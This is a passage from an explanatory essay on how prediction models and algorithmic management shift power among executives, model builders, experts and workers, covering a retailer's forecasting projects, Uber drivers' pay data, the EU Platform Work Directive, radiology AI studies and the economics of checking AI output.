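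Under pressure to deliver something, the developers built what finance wanted. They tried it in 20 stores, where it made no difference to revenue or costs because the store managers ignored it. Executives cancelled the project in November 2023 and began looking for a product from an outside supplier.

Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the company had organized the two tasks. One group was responsible for allocation. The work was central to its members' jobs, and they all did it in much the same way. Scheduling had none of these features. With only two projects, the study can't show which feature mattered most. The developers also had an existing forecast to improve in the first project and had to start from scratch in the second.

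The distinction between prediction and judgment explains much of this. The allocators complained mainly about bad forecasts, which a better model could fix. But even a perfect forecast of visitors would not have settled whether a store should cut a senior salesperson's hours to save money. The store managers kept their influence partly because the disagreement was about aims, and partly because they drew up the schedule.

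The allocators' experience also complicates Crozier's account. Like the tobacco maintenance workers, they alone were responsible for an essential task, but this made it easy for developers to find them, get an introduction from their boss and learn what they knew from a few interviews. Sole responsibility protected the maintenance workers because somebody still had to repair the machine. But an allocator's decision was a number, and once a model could produce a good one, the company needed fewer people to check it.

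Narayanan and colleagues present the allocators' cooperation as evidence against the view that experts hold back when technology threatens their core work. It does show that experts sometimes share freely, but the cuts to the allocators' jobs suggest that they underestimated the threat. Narayanan and colleagues link those cuts to the new forecasts, though a fashion retailer could have had other reasons to cut staff in those years.

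### Would a model that answers questions replace the interpreter?

Anyone can now ask a language model a question in plain language and get a plain-language answer. This would immediately remove some of the need for the Dutch intelligence officers. Nobody would have to select 168 time slots by hand, and a model connected to the police databases could look for recent burglaries or known suspects near each red square. Customer-support agents already get suggestions directly from an assistant, without an interpreter.

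The police managers, however, could have questioned the intelligence officers at any meeting, but chose to look at their phones. They wanted someone to tell them what to do in one sentence. A chatbot can supply that sentence too, but the chatbot then reduces 56 places to two, following instructions that someone else wrote. Model staff who write those instructions might have more influence than the intelligence officers did, and be harder to notice. If the organization rents the assistant, the supplier will make some of the choices.

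A language model can also give a fluent explanation that is wrong. If a manager asks why a square is red, it can plausibly cite student houses and weak locks whether or not those variables affected the score. To be reliable, it would have to retrieve the actual breakdown from the forecasting model, and somebody would have to build that connection and check that it works. The people who can do this would keep an advantage over everyone else, though there may be far fewer of them than there were interpreters.

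Easy access would make deception harder. The intelligence officers could replace the predictions unnoticed because no manager ever looked at them. A manager who could ask "does CAS agree with this slide?" would find out in ten seconds, and the officers would have to expect that someone might ask. The account managers at the telecoms company would also have benefited if executives could have asked how many of the recorded leads came from customers the salespeople already knew. But a language model could answer that only if the company had kept honest records, and both sides in that dispute had reasons not to keep them.

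These are inferences from older cases, in which interpreters worked with models that were hard to operate and whose builders wouldn't explain them. Letting people ask a model questions in plain language removes the difficulty of operating it, but doesn't make its builders explain it.

### What made the influence last

Model staff gained most where executives relied on their account of the results. The telecoms data scientists could report a success that nobody had verified, and the intelligence officers could present advice with no source. At Weave, the developers had to compare stores that used their scheduling tool with stores that didn't. When the tool made no difference, they had no other basis for influence. The same kind of trial had raised their standing in the first project. Testing makes the influence of model staff depend more on whether the model works.

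It mattered just as much whether developers still needed the experts afterwards. Weave's new forecast kept working with half as many allocators, whereas the scheduling tool was useless as soon as store managers ignored it. Developers who need continuing cooperation may have to give something in return. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Stice-Lusvardi and others in which data scientists agreed to use sloppy code and look at experimental results too early because colleagues they depended on asked them to. VU Amsterdam's *Avoid 3 ML Development Pitfalls with a Collaborative AI Approach* advises developers to support experts' everyday work instead of building ambitious tools. It draws on ethnographic research, including a failed attempt to identify cucumber traits for plant breeders.

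Narayanan and colleagues suggest giving developers some formal authority, for example by setting a deadline for experts to answer their meeting requests. This would help developers get access to experts, but it wouldn't have resolved the scheduling dispute. Finance, district managers and store managers wanted different things, and only an executive could have chosen between them. An executive who left that choice to the developers would have given them real authority over what counts as a good schedule. Weave's developers got the chance to make that choice by default, and they built what the finance team asked for.

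Weave's developers also depended on executives because they were easier to replace from outside than an intelligence officer who knew the neighbourhoods and the managers' habits would have been. Much of their expertise was in building forecasting and scheduling software, which other companies sell. Although their team had quintupled in four years, when the second project failed, executives next looked at what they could buy.

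## What happens when managers can predict workers but workers cannot predict the system?

Executives can also buy algorithmic management software, which does part of a manager's job. In a warehouse, for example, it may choose which item a worker fetches next and alert a supervisor if the worker falls behind.

Such software makes workers easier to predict, but often makes it harder for them to predict their employer. The production workers in the tobacco factories at least knew the rules they worked under. A driver for the ride-hailing company Uber can't tell why the app offers her £9 for one trip and £12 for a similar one, while Uber has a record of the trips she has accepted and refused. In Crozier's terms, her next fare is a source of uncertainty that Uber largely controls. His argument implies that Uber gains power over her from her uncertainty about fares as well as from its record of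 her choices.

Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom Under Algorithms*, points out that people who work for a human manager have many social ways to predict what the manager will do. They can watch how he treats their colleagues or ask him, but a driver can't do that with an app.

At Uber, the executives own the software and the company's own modelers maintain it. Many other employers rent their software from a supplier, whose staff may be the only people who know exactly how it scores a worker.

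### Ordinary workplaces

Platforms such as Uber rely on algorithmic management most heavily, but it is also common elsewhere. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States on whether their firms used software for any of 15 tasks, from allocating shifts to sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used software for at least one of these tasks, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the US managers said their firm used it for ten or more.

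These figures are high partly because the definition includes software that only collects data, so an electronic timesheet could count. Many of the tools involve no AI. In the European countries, 69% of firms used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% to evaluate them. They monitored working time, speed and completed tasks more often than location, health or the content of calls and emails. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance.

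Managers who used the tools mostly thought the tools improved their decisions, and reported having more autonomy. But 27% said they couldn't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. A manager who can't follow a recommendation can't explain it to her staff. In those firms, some of the real authority over staff may lie with the people who work on the model or with the software supplier.

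The OECD didn't ask workers what they knew, but UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, based on a survey of about 1,400 European workers, reports that one in three were "left in the dark". UNI Europa is a union federation, so its respondents may not be typical of European workers.

### Six uses of the software

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from several fields and identifies six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct work by restricting and recommending, evaluate it by recording and rating, and discipline workers by replacing and rewarding. Each of these methods can change how much workers and employers depend on one another.

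- **Restricting** limits what workers can see or do. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, had software that reacted when somebody typed a word such as "Skype" or "email" in a chat with a client. It reminded them that they had agreed not to work together outside the platform. A freelancer who can't take her clients with her has a worse outside option.
- **Recommending** steers workers towards a particular choice. Amazon's software stored goods on whichever warehouse shelves had space, so workers couldn't work out for themselves where anything was. When the software broke down, they had no way to find the items. Knowing the shelves had once made an experienced worker harder to replace.
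- **Recording** tracks what workers do. Klick Health, a Canadian healthcare consultancy, used machine learning to calculate how long tasks usually took and to alert managers when a project was going off track. Its managers had less need to rely on what staff told them about how long a job would take.
- **Rating** turns these records and other people's opinions into a score. One company combined ratings from managers, colleagues and clients with data on budgets and deadlines, and gave contractors with high scores better access to projects. A contractor who left would probably have to build a reputation from nothing somewhere else.
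- **Replacing** removes workers quickly or automatically. Ride-hailing platforms deactivated the accounts of drivers whose passenger ratings or acceptance rates were too low. With plenty of other drivers logged in, a platform loses little by removing one.
- **Rewarding** gives compliant workers immediate benefits. On platforms such as Uber and the food-delivery service Caviar, workers who followed the app's assignments got more work and higher pay. They then had more to lose by refusing the next one.

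Employers did most of these things long before they had algorithms. Assembly lines set the pace of work, and company rules determined who got a promotion. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms are faster, more comprehensive and harder to understand than these earlier methods. They say algorithms are harder to understand because companies keep their rules secret, most workers lack the technical training, and some machine-learning models are hard for even specialists to interpret. A law that requires disclosure directly addresses only the secrecy.

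Secrecy can also have a legitimate purpose. Many platforms hide their rating formulas to discourage manipulation, which may benefit workers whose competitors would otherwise inflate their own ratings.

### What Uber drivers found in their own records

The most detailed evidence about a hidden pay system comes from drivers' own data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024, contributed by 258 British drivers. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use their legal right to see the data a company holds on them.

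The records cover a change in how Uber set pay. Fares used to depend on a trip's distance and duration, and just before the change Uber took a fixed 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently with the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors Uber doesn't disclose.

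Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average hourly pay fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after it. These figures count time spent waiting for jobs but don't deduct the cost of fuel, insurance and maintenance. Without waiting time, which Uber prefers to leave out, hourly pay fell by only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. So most of the fall came from longer waits, which may have had more to do with the number of drivers on the road than with the pay formula.

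The amount Uber kept for each hour a driver worked on trips, before its other costs, rose by 38% between the periods that Binns and colleagues compared. Uber has said that its share remained stable, and its average percentage of the fare was still 25%. It could keep more at the same average percentage because it now took a larger percentage of expensive trips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver completes one trip for £10 and another for £40. At a flat 25%, Uber gets £12.50. If it takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its average percentage is still 25%, but it gets £1 + £16 = £17. A driver who sees only the average percentage can't detect the difference.

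The researchers also tested whether past experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained simple statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and used them to predict pay in later years. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, which suggests that what drivers had learned about pay suddenly no longer helped them predict it.

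However, that number exaggerates the break. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on trips in 2023, so the new system cannot have made all earlier experience worthless. Simple models like this can also fail badly when a single variable changes its meaning, and Uber changed some of its data fields in 2022.

A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, so pay under the new system was quite predictable to anyone with thousands of recent trips to study. A driver relying on her own memory was at a disadvantage against a company with everyone's records, even if the formula was fairly stable.

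The study has other limits. Its 258 drivers had asked a campaigning organization for help, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most, and they are a small share of the roughly 100,000 in the country. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

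### Prediction, surveillance or nowhere else to go?

Suppose passengers want two trips. One driver, Amir, will do a trip for £9, and another, Beth, only for £13. A platform that pays everyone the same must offer both drivers £13, for a total of £26. If it can predict what each will accept, it spends £22, and Amir gets £4 less. Now suppose a rival app pays £12 for the same trip. Amir will no longer drive for the platform for less than £12, so the prediction saves it only £1.

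In this example, the platform needs surveillance to learn what Amir has accepted before, and prediction lets it pay him the least he will accept, which depends on his alternatives. The British union federation TUC argues that real platforms work similarly, with dynamic pay "continually probing what rates workers will accept" in a labour market that leaves workers little choice.

The Uber records don't establish that the company paid less to drivers who would take almost anything. If it did, the drivers with the highest acceptance rates should have lost the most. But drivers whose hourly pay held up after the change had slightly higher acceptance rates than those whose pay fell. Uber may have been rewarding acceptance, or the small difference may mean nothing.

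Surveillance can weaken workers without any sophisticated prediction. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch describe research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. They also cite a 2020 Bologna court ruling that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Deliveroo needed attendance records to do this, but it didn't need to forecast anyone's behaviour.

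Workers' lack of good alternatives probably does the most to weaken their bargaining power. Kellogg and colleagues cite a 2018 study of online labour platforms by Wood, Lehdonvirta and Graham, in which workers with specialized skills could gain even more opportunities while those with fewer skills became more powerless. Both groups worked under algorithmic management, but clients could replace the less skilled workers much more easily. The same reasoning suggests that recording an office worker's every keystroke will do little to weaken her position if three competitors want to hire her.

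No study described here varies prediction, surveillance and alternatives separately, so we can only judge their relative importance. An experiment could help separate them by showing a random group of drivers how an app calculated each offer. If those drivers became choosier and earned more, hidden rules would be part of the problem. If they understood the offers better but accepted them anyway, the lack of alternatives would be the likelier explanation.

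### Guessing, pooling and logging off

Drivers who try to infer the rules on their own can end up worse off. One driver in the Binns study refused two jobs, got no more offers for a while, and wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" He decided he had better accept the next job whether or not it suited him. The gap may have been a penalty applied by Uber's software or a lack of customers nearby. Suspecting a penalty can make drivers as compliant as actually receiving one, at no cost to the company.

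Workers can reduce this problem by sharing their findings, because a pattern that one driver can't see in a week of data may be obvious in data from a thousand drivers. Workers for the American delivery service Shipt, for example, helped researchers develop a calculator that collected and compared their pay data. Employees can also withhold what they know, as some do when they suspect they are training a model, but app workers have less to withhold because the platform already records almost everything it needs.

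Other workers change the data the system uses. In the INFORMS opinion piece *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025), Samuele Murtinu describes Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged in and out so that the app would register a shortage and raise fares. He explains that workers who can't see inside an algorithm concentrate on the data it receives about them. He gives no figures for what the drivers gained. The tactic is fragile because any driver who stays online can collect the higher fares without giving up work, and the company can change how it measures a shortage.

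Kellogg and colleagues describe a prominent marketplace for skilled freelancers that replaced its star ratings, which everyone could understand, with an opaque score. Freelancers then had little idea what the platform was rating them on or how it used the result, and what they had learned about earning stars was no longer much use.

British Uber drivers have had both kinds of outcome. In 2021 they won a Supreme Court ruling that they were workers entitled to the minimum wage and that waiting for a job counted as work. Uber still pays them only for driving to and carrying passengers. After it introduced dynamic pricing, it also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid. Some drivers asked their passengers, and one found that he had received £32 of a £64 fare. Uber then banned drivers from asking. Drivers recovered much of the missing information by pooling their records, and Uber now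 shows each driver its average weekly cut, but not its cut of a particular trip.

The court case gave the drivers enforceable rights, and their data gave them better arguments, but neither gave them a say in how Uber sets pay, which the company could redesign by itself. One driver said they had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

A group of French drivers achieved a clearer change by complaining together to regulators. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 of them complained through a human rights group, and the case went to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or poor reviews between 2018 and 2022, and fined it almost €825 million.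 Uber has stopped the practice but is appealing against the fine. The drivers regained some protection against losing their income overnight, which they could not have won by logging off, because a regulator could order the company to stop.

### What workers can demand by law

The main new law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers work that people find through digital platforms, so it doesn't protect most warehouse or office staff. One of its rules bars platforms from using personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively.

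National governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the next day that only four of the 27 had done so. They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote just before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country passes its law, a driver there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a whistle-blower directive.

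#### The right to information

Platforms must tell workers what their systems monitor and which decisions those systems make or support. They must also disclose the main factors in those decisions, the relative importance of each factor, and the grounds for suspending an account. Platforms must provide this information by a worker's first working day and before any change that affects working conditions. Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave, which could improve their outside options if other platforms accept those records.

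Giving workers information doesn't by itself oblige anyone to pay them more. A driver who learns that her low acceptance rate reduces her offers can better decide which trips to refuse, but the rule still applies to her.

The OECD describes American regulation as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. Some of these rules give workers a right to information about narrow parts of the job. Since 2022, for example, California's Assembly Bill 701 has required large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what quotas they must meet.

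#### The right to human review

Under the directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must respond to her request within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

Human review could matter a great deal. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. But overwork or fear of blame can keep a reviewer from overriding the software, as it can with merchants and forecasters. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring that the people who oversee these systems have the training and authority to override them and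 are protected from dismissal for doing so.

Workers outside platforms have a weaker version of this right. The EU's general data protection law, on which the Dutch authority based its fine, restricts decisions that software makes entirely by itself. An employer can avoid the restriction by giving a person a genuine part in the decision.

California's legislature passed a broader measure, Senate Bill 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

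#### The right to a share in the decision

Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce an automated system or substantially change one. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable fees. Consultation lets the representatives object before the software is running, when it is easier to change, but they cannot block it. It also covers only employees. Drivers who are genuinely self-employed have the rights to information and review but not to consultation. Who gets consulted therefore depends partly on another part of the directive, which requires courts to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work.

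German employees can already go further if they have elected a works council, which represents a workplace's staff. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

This right hasn't kept such software out. In the OECD survey, 64% of German firms used monitoring tools, the lowest rate among the four European countries but only slightly below the average of 67%. A works council may have more influence over how a tool works than over whether the firm buys it. For example, it could insist that supervisors see a team's results but not each person's.

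In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested whether talks of this kind can produce a better design. Workers at three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system that the researchers could alter to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they thought would preserve the productivity gains while improving the jobs. Milanez acknowledges that three firms are very few and calls for larger studies. Agreement is also easier in a simulation, where a faster pace doesn't put anybody's job or bonus at risk.

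## Which experts gain power as other knowledge becomes predictable?

Making an organization more predictable can strengthen some of the people in it. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier wrote that where rules settle almost everything, power over whatever they leave unsettled "increases in direct ratio to its rarity". His main example was the tobacco maintenance workers, but he also mentioned low-ranking employees in French public agencies whose opinions could decide important matters only because they held a strategic position in an otherwise over-regulated system. He called it a paradox that experts became more independent as the organization regulated its staff more narrowly.

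An expert can gain power partly because his work becomes more valuable when other problems can be prevented. Suppose five unrelated faults can each stop a factory on 20% of days, and a day's output is worth 100. A mechanic can prevent one fault, and nobody can prevent the other four. His work raises the chance of a working day from 0.8⁵, or about 33%, to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it is worth about 8 a day. If a model then helps the factory prevent the other four, his work raises the chance from 80% to 100% and is worth 20 a day.

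An expert gains power only if neither the model nor anyone else can handle the problem as well. Which experts gain power therefore depends on what uncertainty models leave and who can cope with it. The most likely candidates are people who handle rare cases, people who check what models produce, and people who answer for the results.

### Rare cases

A model learns from past examples, so people might continue to handle rare cases. The long-tail hypothesis applies this argument to radiology. Many diseases are rare individually but together affect a large share of patients, and the radiologist Curtis Langlotz argued in 2019 that radiologists would stay relevant because they know these diseases.

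*Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 227 radiologists with two AI models on chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital, across 79 conditions. One model, CheXpert, was trained on X-rays labelled for particular conditions and could assess only 12 of the conditions. The other, CheXzero, was trained on more than 377,000 X-rays and the reports radiologists had written about them, so it could assess conditions that nobody had labelled.

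The researchers measured how often each reader ranked two patients in the same order as a panel of specialists did. A coin toss would score 50%. The radiologists averaged 58% and CheXzero 67%. CheXpert scored 72% on its 12 conditions, but these made up less than 60% of positive cases, and counting the other conditions as guesses lowered its score to below 54%. The older type of model didn't cover the rare diseases, so radiologists still had to assess them, but the newer type covered them too. For 45 of the conditions, though, the panel gave no patient more than a 50% chance of having the disease, so much of the test consisted of ranking improbable cases.

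*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same radiologists worked with AI. CheXpert's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing these predictions didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments, although both were based on the same X-ray. Their advantage over the model came from notes and test results that privacy rules made hard to collect for training. A hospital's executives could remove much of that advantage by giving a newer model access to the notes.

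Both experiments used older models. Newer ones have improved quickly on *Radiology's Last Exam*, a test of difficult scans. In September 2025, the best model got about 30% right and radiologists got 83%. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by November, ahead of trainees at 45%.

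A second version in 2026 also asked how confident each reader was and let them answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on raw accuracy. But on the main score, which penalized confident mistakes, the radiologists got 989 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Apparently the same Gemini model had been 32 points behind on the first version, so the near tie in accuracy doesn't show that models caught up between the two. The second version's cases or rules must account for much of the difference. Newer models have come out since.

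Specialized models have gone further. In September 2026, the journal *Science* published a model from Alibaba's research institute and several hospitals that looks for 146 conditions in abdominal scans. It outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The other three, all senior radiologists, did only slightly better. In some tests, junior radiologists using the model detected more disease than senior ones did. The developers released the model openly, so hospital executives can run it without depending on one supplier.

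The scarce resource may then be the hospital's archive. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from routine care. It outperformed leading general models, whose developers have no access to such scans. Control of the archive gives hospital executives bargaining power, even if the radiologists who wrote its reports gain none.

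General models still fail on some hard cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead a reader who relies on familiar patterns. It found that models stop reading an image at the first finding, so a radiologist who reliably spots the second problem can still catch what a model misses. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

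However, the uncertainty that remains around rare diseases gives doctors no power if they can't diagnose them. *RareLens* (2026) tested an AI system on 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. The system flagged 78% of the rare cases as possibly rare, while doctors working alone flagged 37%. The system was correct at every stage from first suspicion to prognosis in 21% of rare cases, and the doctors were in under 1%.

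A specialist who can handle rare cases may keep her position for a while, but her substitutes are improving. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which a fairly small, openly available model raised physicians' accuracy in diagnosing rare diseases by 21 percentage points compared with internet search. Rarity should protect experts longest when nobody has recorded the cases, as with a new disease or a machine that exists in only one factory.

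### Checking what models produce

When models do most of the work, someone still has to check whether it is right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this checking will become the main constraint on what an economy can do with AI. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and models learn more, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less, because checking takes human time and some mistakes appear only years later.

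This would explain why AI spread first to tasks where a person can judge the output in seconds, such as chat and short pieces of code. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because competition pushes firms to use the output anyway. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to adopt what they call a "sandwich", in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. Value then moves to those who can verify results and to reliable records of what is true.

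However, an employer can skip the check. Suppose a model drafts contracts, and one in 50 contains a mistake that costs the firm €2,000. A lawyer who catches every mistake saves an average of €40 per contract, or €800 a day if she checks 20. If a better model makes the same mistake in one contract in 500, she saves €80 a day, probably less than her pay. The firm may now produce far more contracts than anyone could read, which makes verification scarcer, but the lawyer has less bargaining power. If clients bear half the losses, her checks save the firm half as much, so it has even less reason to employ her.

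The lawyer would do better if the stakes rose as mistakes became rarer. If the firm used the improved model for large mergers, where a mistake costs €100,000, she would save €4,000 a day. So a checker's position depends on what executives do with a more reliable model and whether they think she will notice its mistakes. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Langlotz describes a role in which radiologists evaluate AI decisions to find the rare wrong one. That is a different skill from reading scans, and good radiologists may not be good at it.

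Some evidence that the bottleneck moves comes from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026, in *AI in Science*). The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A longer queue should strengthen whoever decides which experiment runs next, perhaps the head of a laboratory or the manager of a shared microscope. However, the survey relied on scientists' own estimates of their backlogs and didn't measure anyone's influence.

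Checkers also help train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse, and the support worker's corrected reply in an earlier example is a small case of it. Firms could have one model check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that models may share blind spots. Checkers lose their advantage soonest where a computer can verify the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof. They should keep it longer where someone has to run a physical experiment or wait several years to see whether a bridge holds.

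### Answering for the result

A licence can preserve a role no matter how accurate the model becomes. If the law requires a doctor to sign every scan report, an unsigned report is worthless to the hospital, whether the model is right 80% or 99.9% of the time. The hospital's fallback without a doctor therefore stays at zero in the wage formula used earlier.

Radiologists have done well so far. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them because AI would soon do better. In 2025, their average American income was $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. A version of the same article, Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, attributes this partly to regulators and insurers, who have been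 reluctant to approve or cover fully autonomous models. It also notes that models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks and that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. We therefore can't infer from their pay how much the licence alone is worth.

Licensing protects a profession from replacement by machines, but its members still compete with one another for work. With the abdominal model's help, radiologists took 30.7% less time per case, so each could read about 1.44 times as many scans in the same hours (1/0.693). If the number of scans didn't rise, hospitals would need fewer radiologists. Each scan would still require a radiologist's signature, but a radiologist who asked for higher pay would compete with more colleagues willing to accept less.

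Responsibility can also come without power. A doctor who signs hundreds of reports unread still takes the blame for their errors. She has bargaining power only if she can refuse to sign and the hospital can't easily find someone else to do it.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start accepting responsibility for a fee, a business the researchers call "Liability-as-a-Service". An insurer with good records of a model's mistakes could estimate what they would cost and charge the hospital a premium. If the law allowed it, the insurer could answer for the result instead of the doctor, as could a model supplier that guaranteed its product. Utah's prescribing pilot shows that a state can reduce the need for a physician's approval in stages. The advantage doctors get from being responsible for the result could therefore outlast the others by decades or disappear with one change in the law.

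### Which part of the job the model takes

Most experts also do work that requires little expertise. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that an expert's pay depends on whether a machine takes over that work or the more expert part. They compare two American occupations that seemed equally vulnerable to computers 40 years ago. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39%, while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13%, while their numbers rose by 175%.

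Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left the harder problems to the clerks. In an invented example, filing is worth €15 an hour and tracing discrepancies between accounts is worth €35. A clerk who files for five hours and traces discrepancies for three produces (5 × 15) + (3 × 35) = €180 a day. If software does the filing and she spends all eight hours on discrepancies, she produces €280. But a colleague who could only file has no job left, and if the firm has no more discrepancies than before, three clerks can do the work of eight.

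Software and handheld scanners took over the expert part of inventory clerks' work. Suppose a clerk spends three hours a day calculating prices and stock levels, worth €35 an hour, and five hours counting boxes, worth €15 an hour. Her work is worth €180 a day. Once software does the calculations, she spends all eight hours counting, and her work is worth €120. She is also much easier to replace, because many more people can do the job.

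Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by the specialized vocabulary in job descriptions. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, whether or not the number of tasks went up.

The same tool can have opposite effects on two members of a team. An AI that writes routine code frees a senior engineer to spend more time on design, but it takes over the most valuable part of a junior engineer's job. In medicine, Autor and Thompson suggest that AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, if the law lets nurse practitioners diagnose. They expect doctors' organizations to resist this, so who gains power also depends on who is allowed to take responsibility for a diagnosis.

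The theory predicts that automating expert tasks will lower pay but bring more people into the job. Weave, the fashion company described earlier, instead roughly halved its number of allocators after the better forecast took over their most expert task. Autor and Thompson allow for this, because automating tasks also reduces the amount of work to do. Inventory clerks avoided such cuts partly because online shopping created enormous demand for warehouse work. Experts whose hardest task is about to be automated can't count on a similar rise in demand.

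### Fewer novices, fewer experts

Every advantage described so far depends on experts keeping their knowledge up to date and passing it on. Automating entry-level work may interrupt that process. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people are first novices and then experts. Novices do routine work for experts and pick up their tacit knowledge by working alongside them.

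In a simplified example, one expert has a skill level of 100 and another 60. The better expert hires four novices, who all reach 100. The other can't afford any and produces nothing. Then software takes over half the routine work. The better expert now needs only two novices, and the other two go to the weaker expert, who starts producing but can train them only to 60. Output rises immediately, but the next generation's average skill is 80 instead of 100. Employment figures wouldn't show this decline, because no novice has lost a job.

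In the model, the displaced novices would pay to stay with the better expert, but they have no savings, their wages can't fall below zero, and they can't borrow against knowledge because a lender couldn't repossess it. The loss shrinks or disappears if software lets the best experts run more projects and therefore take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though he acknowledges that it doesn't yet show where junior workers end up.

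*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find a general loss of jobs. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

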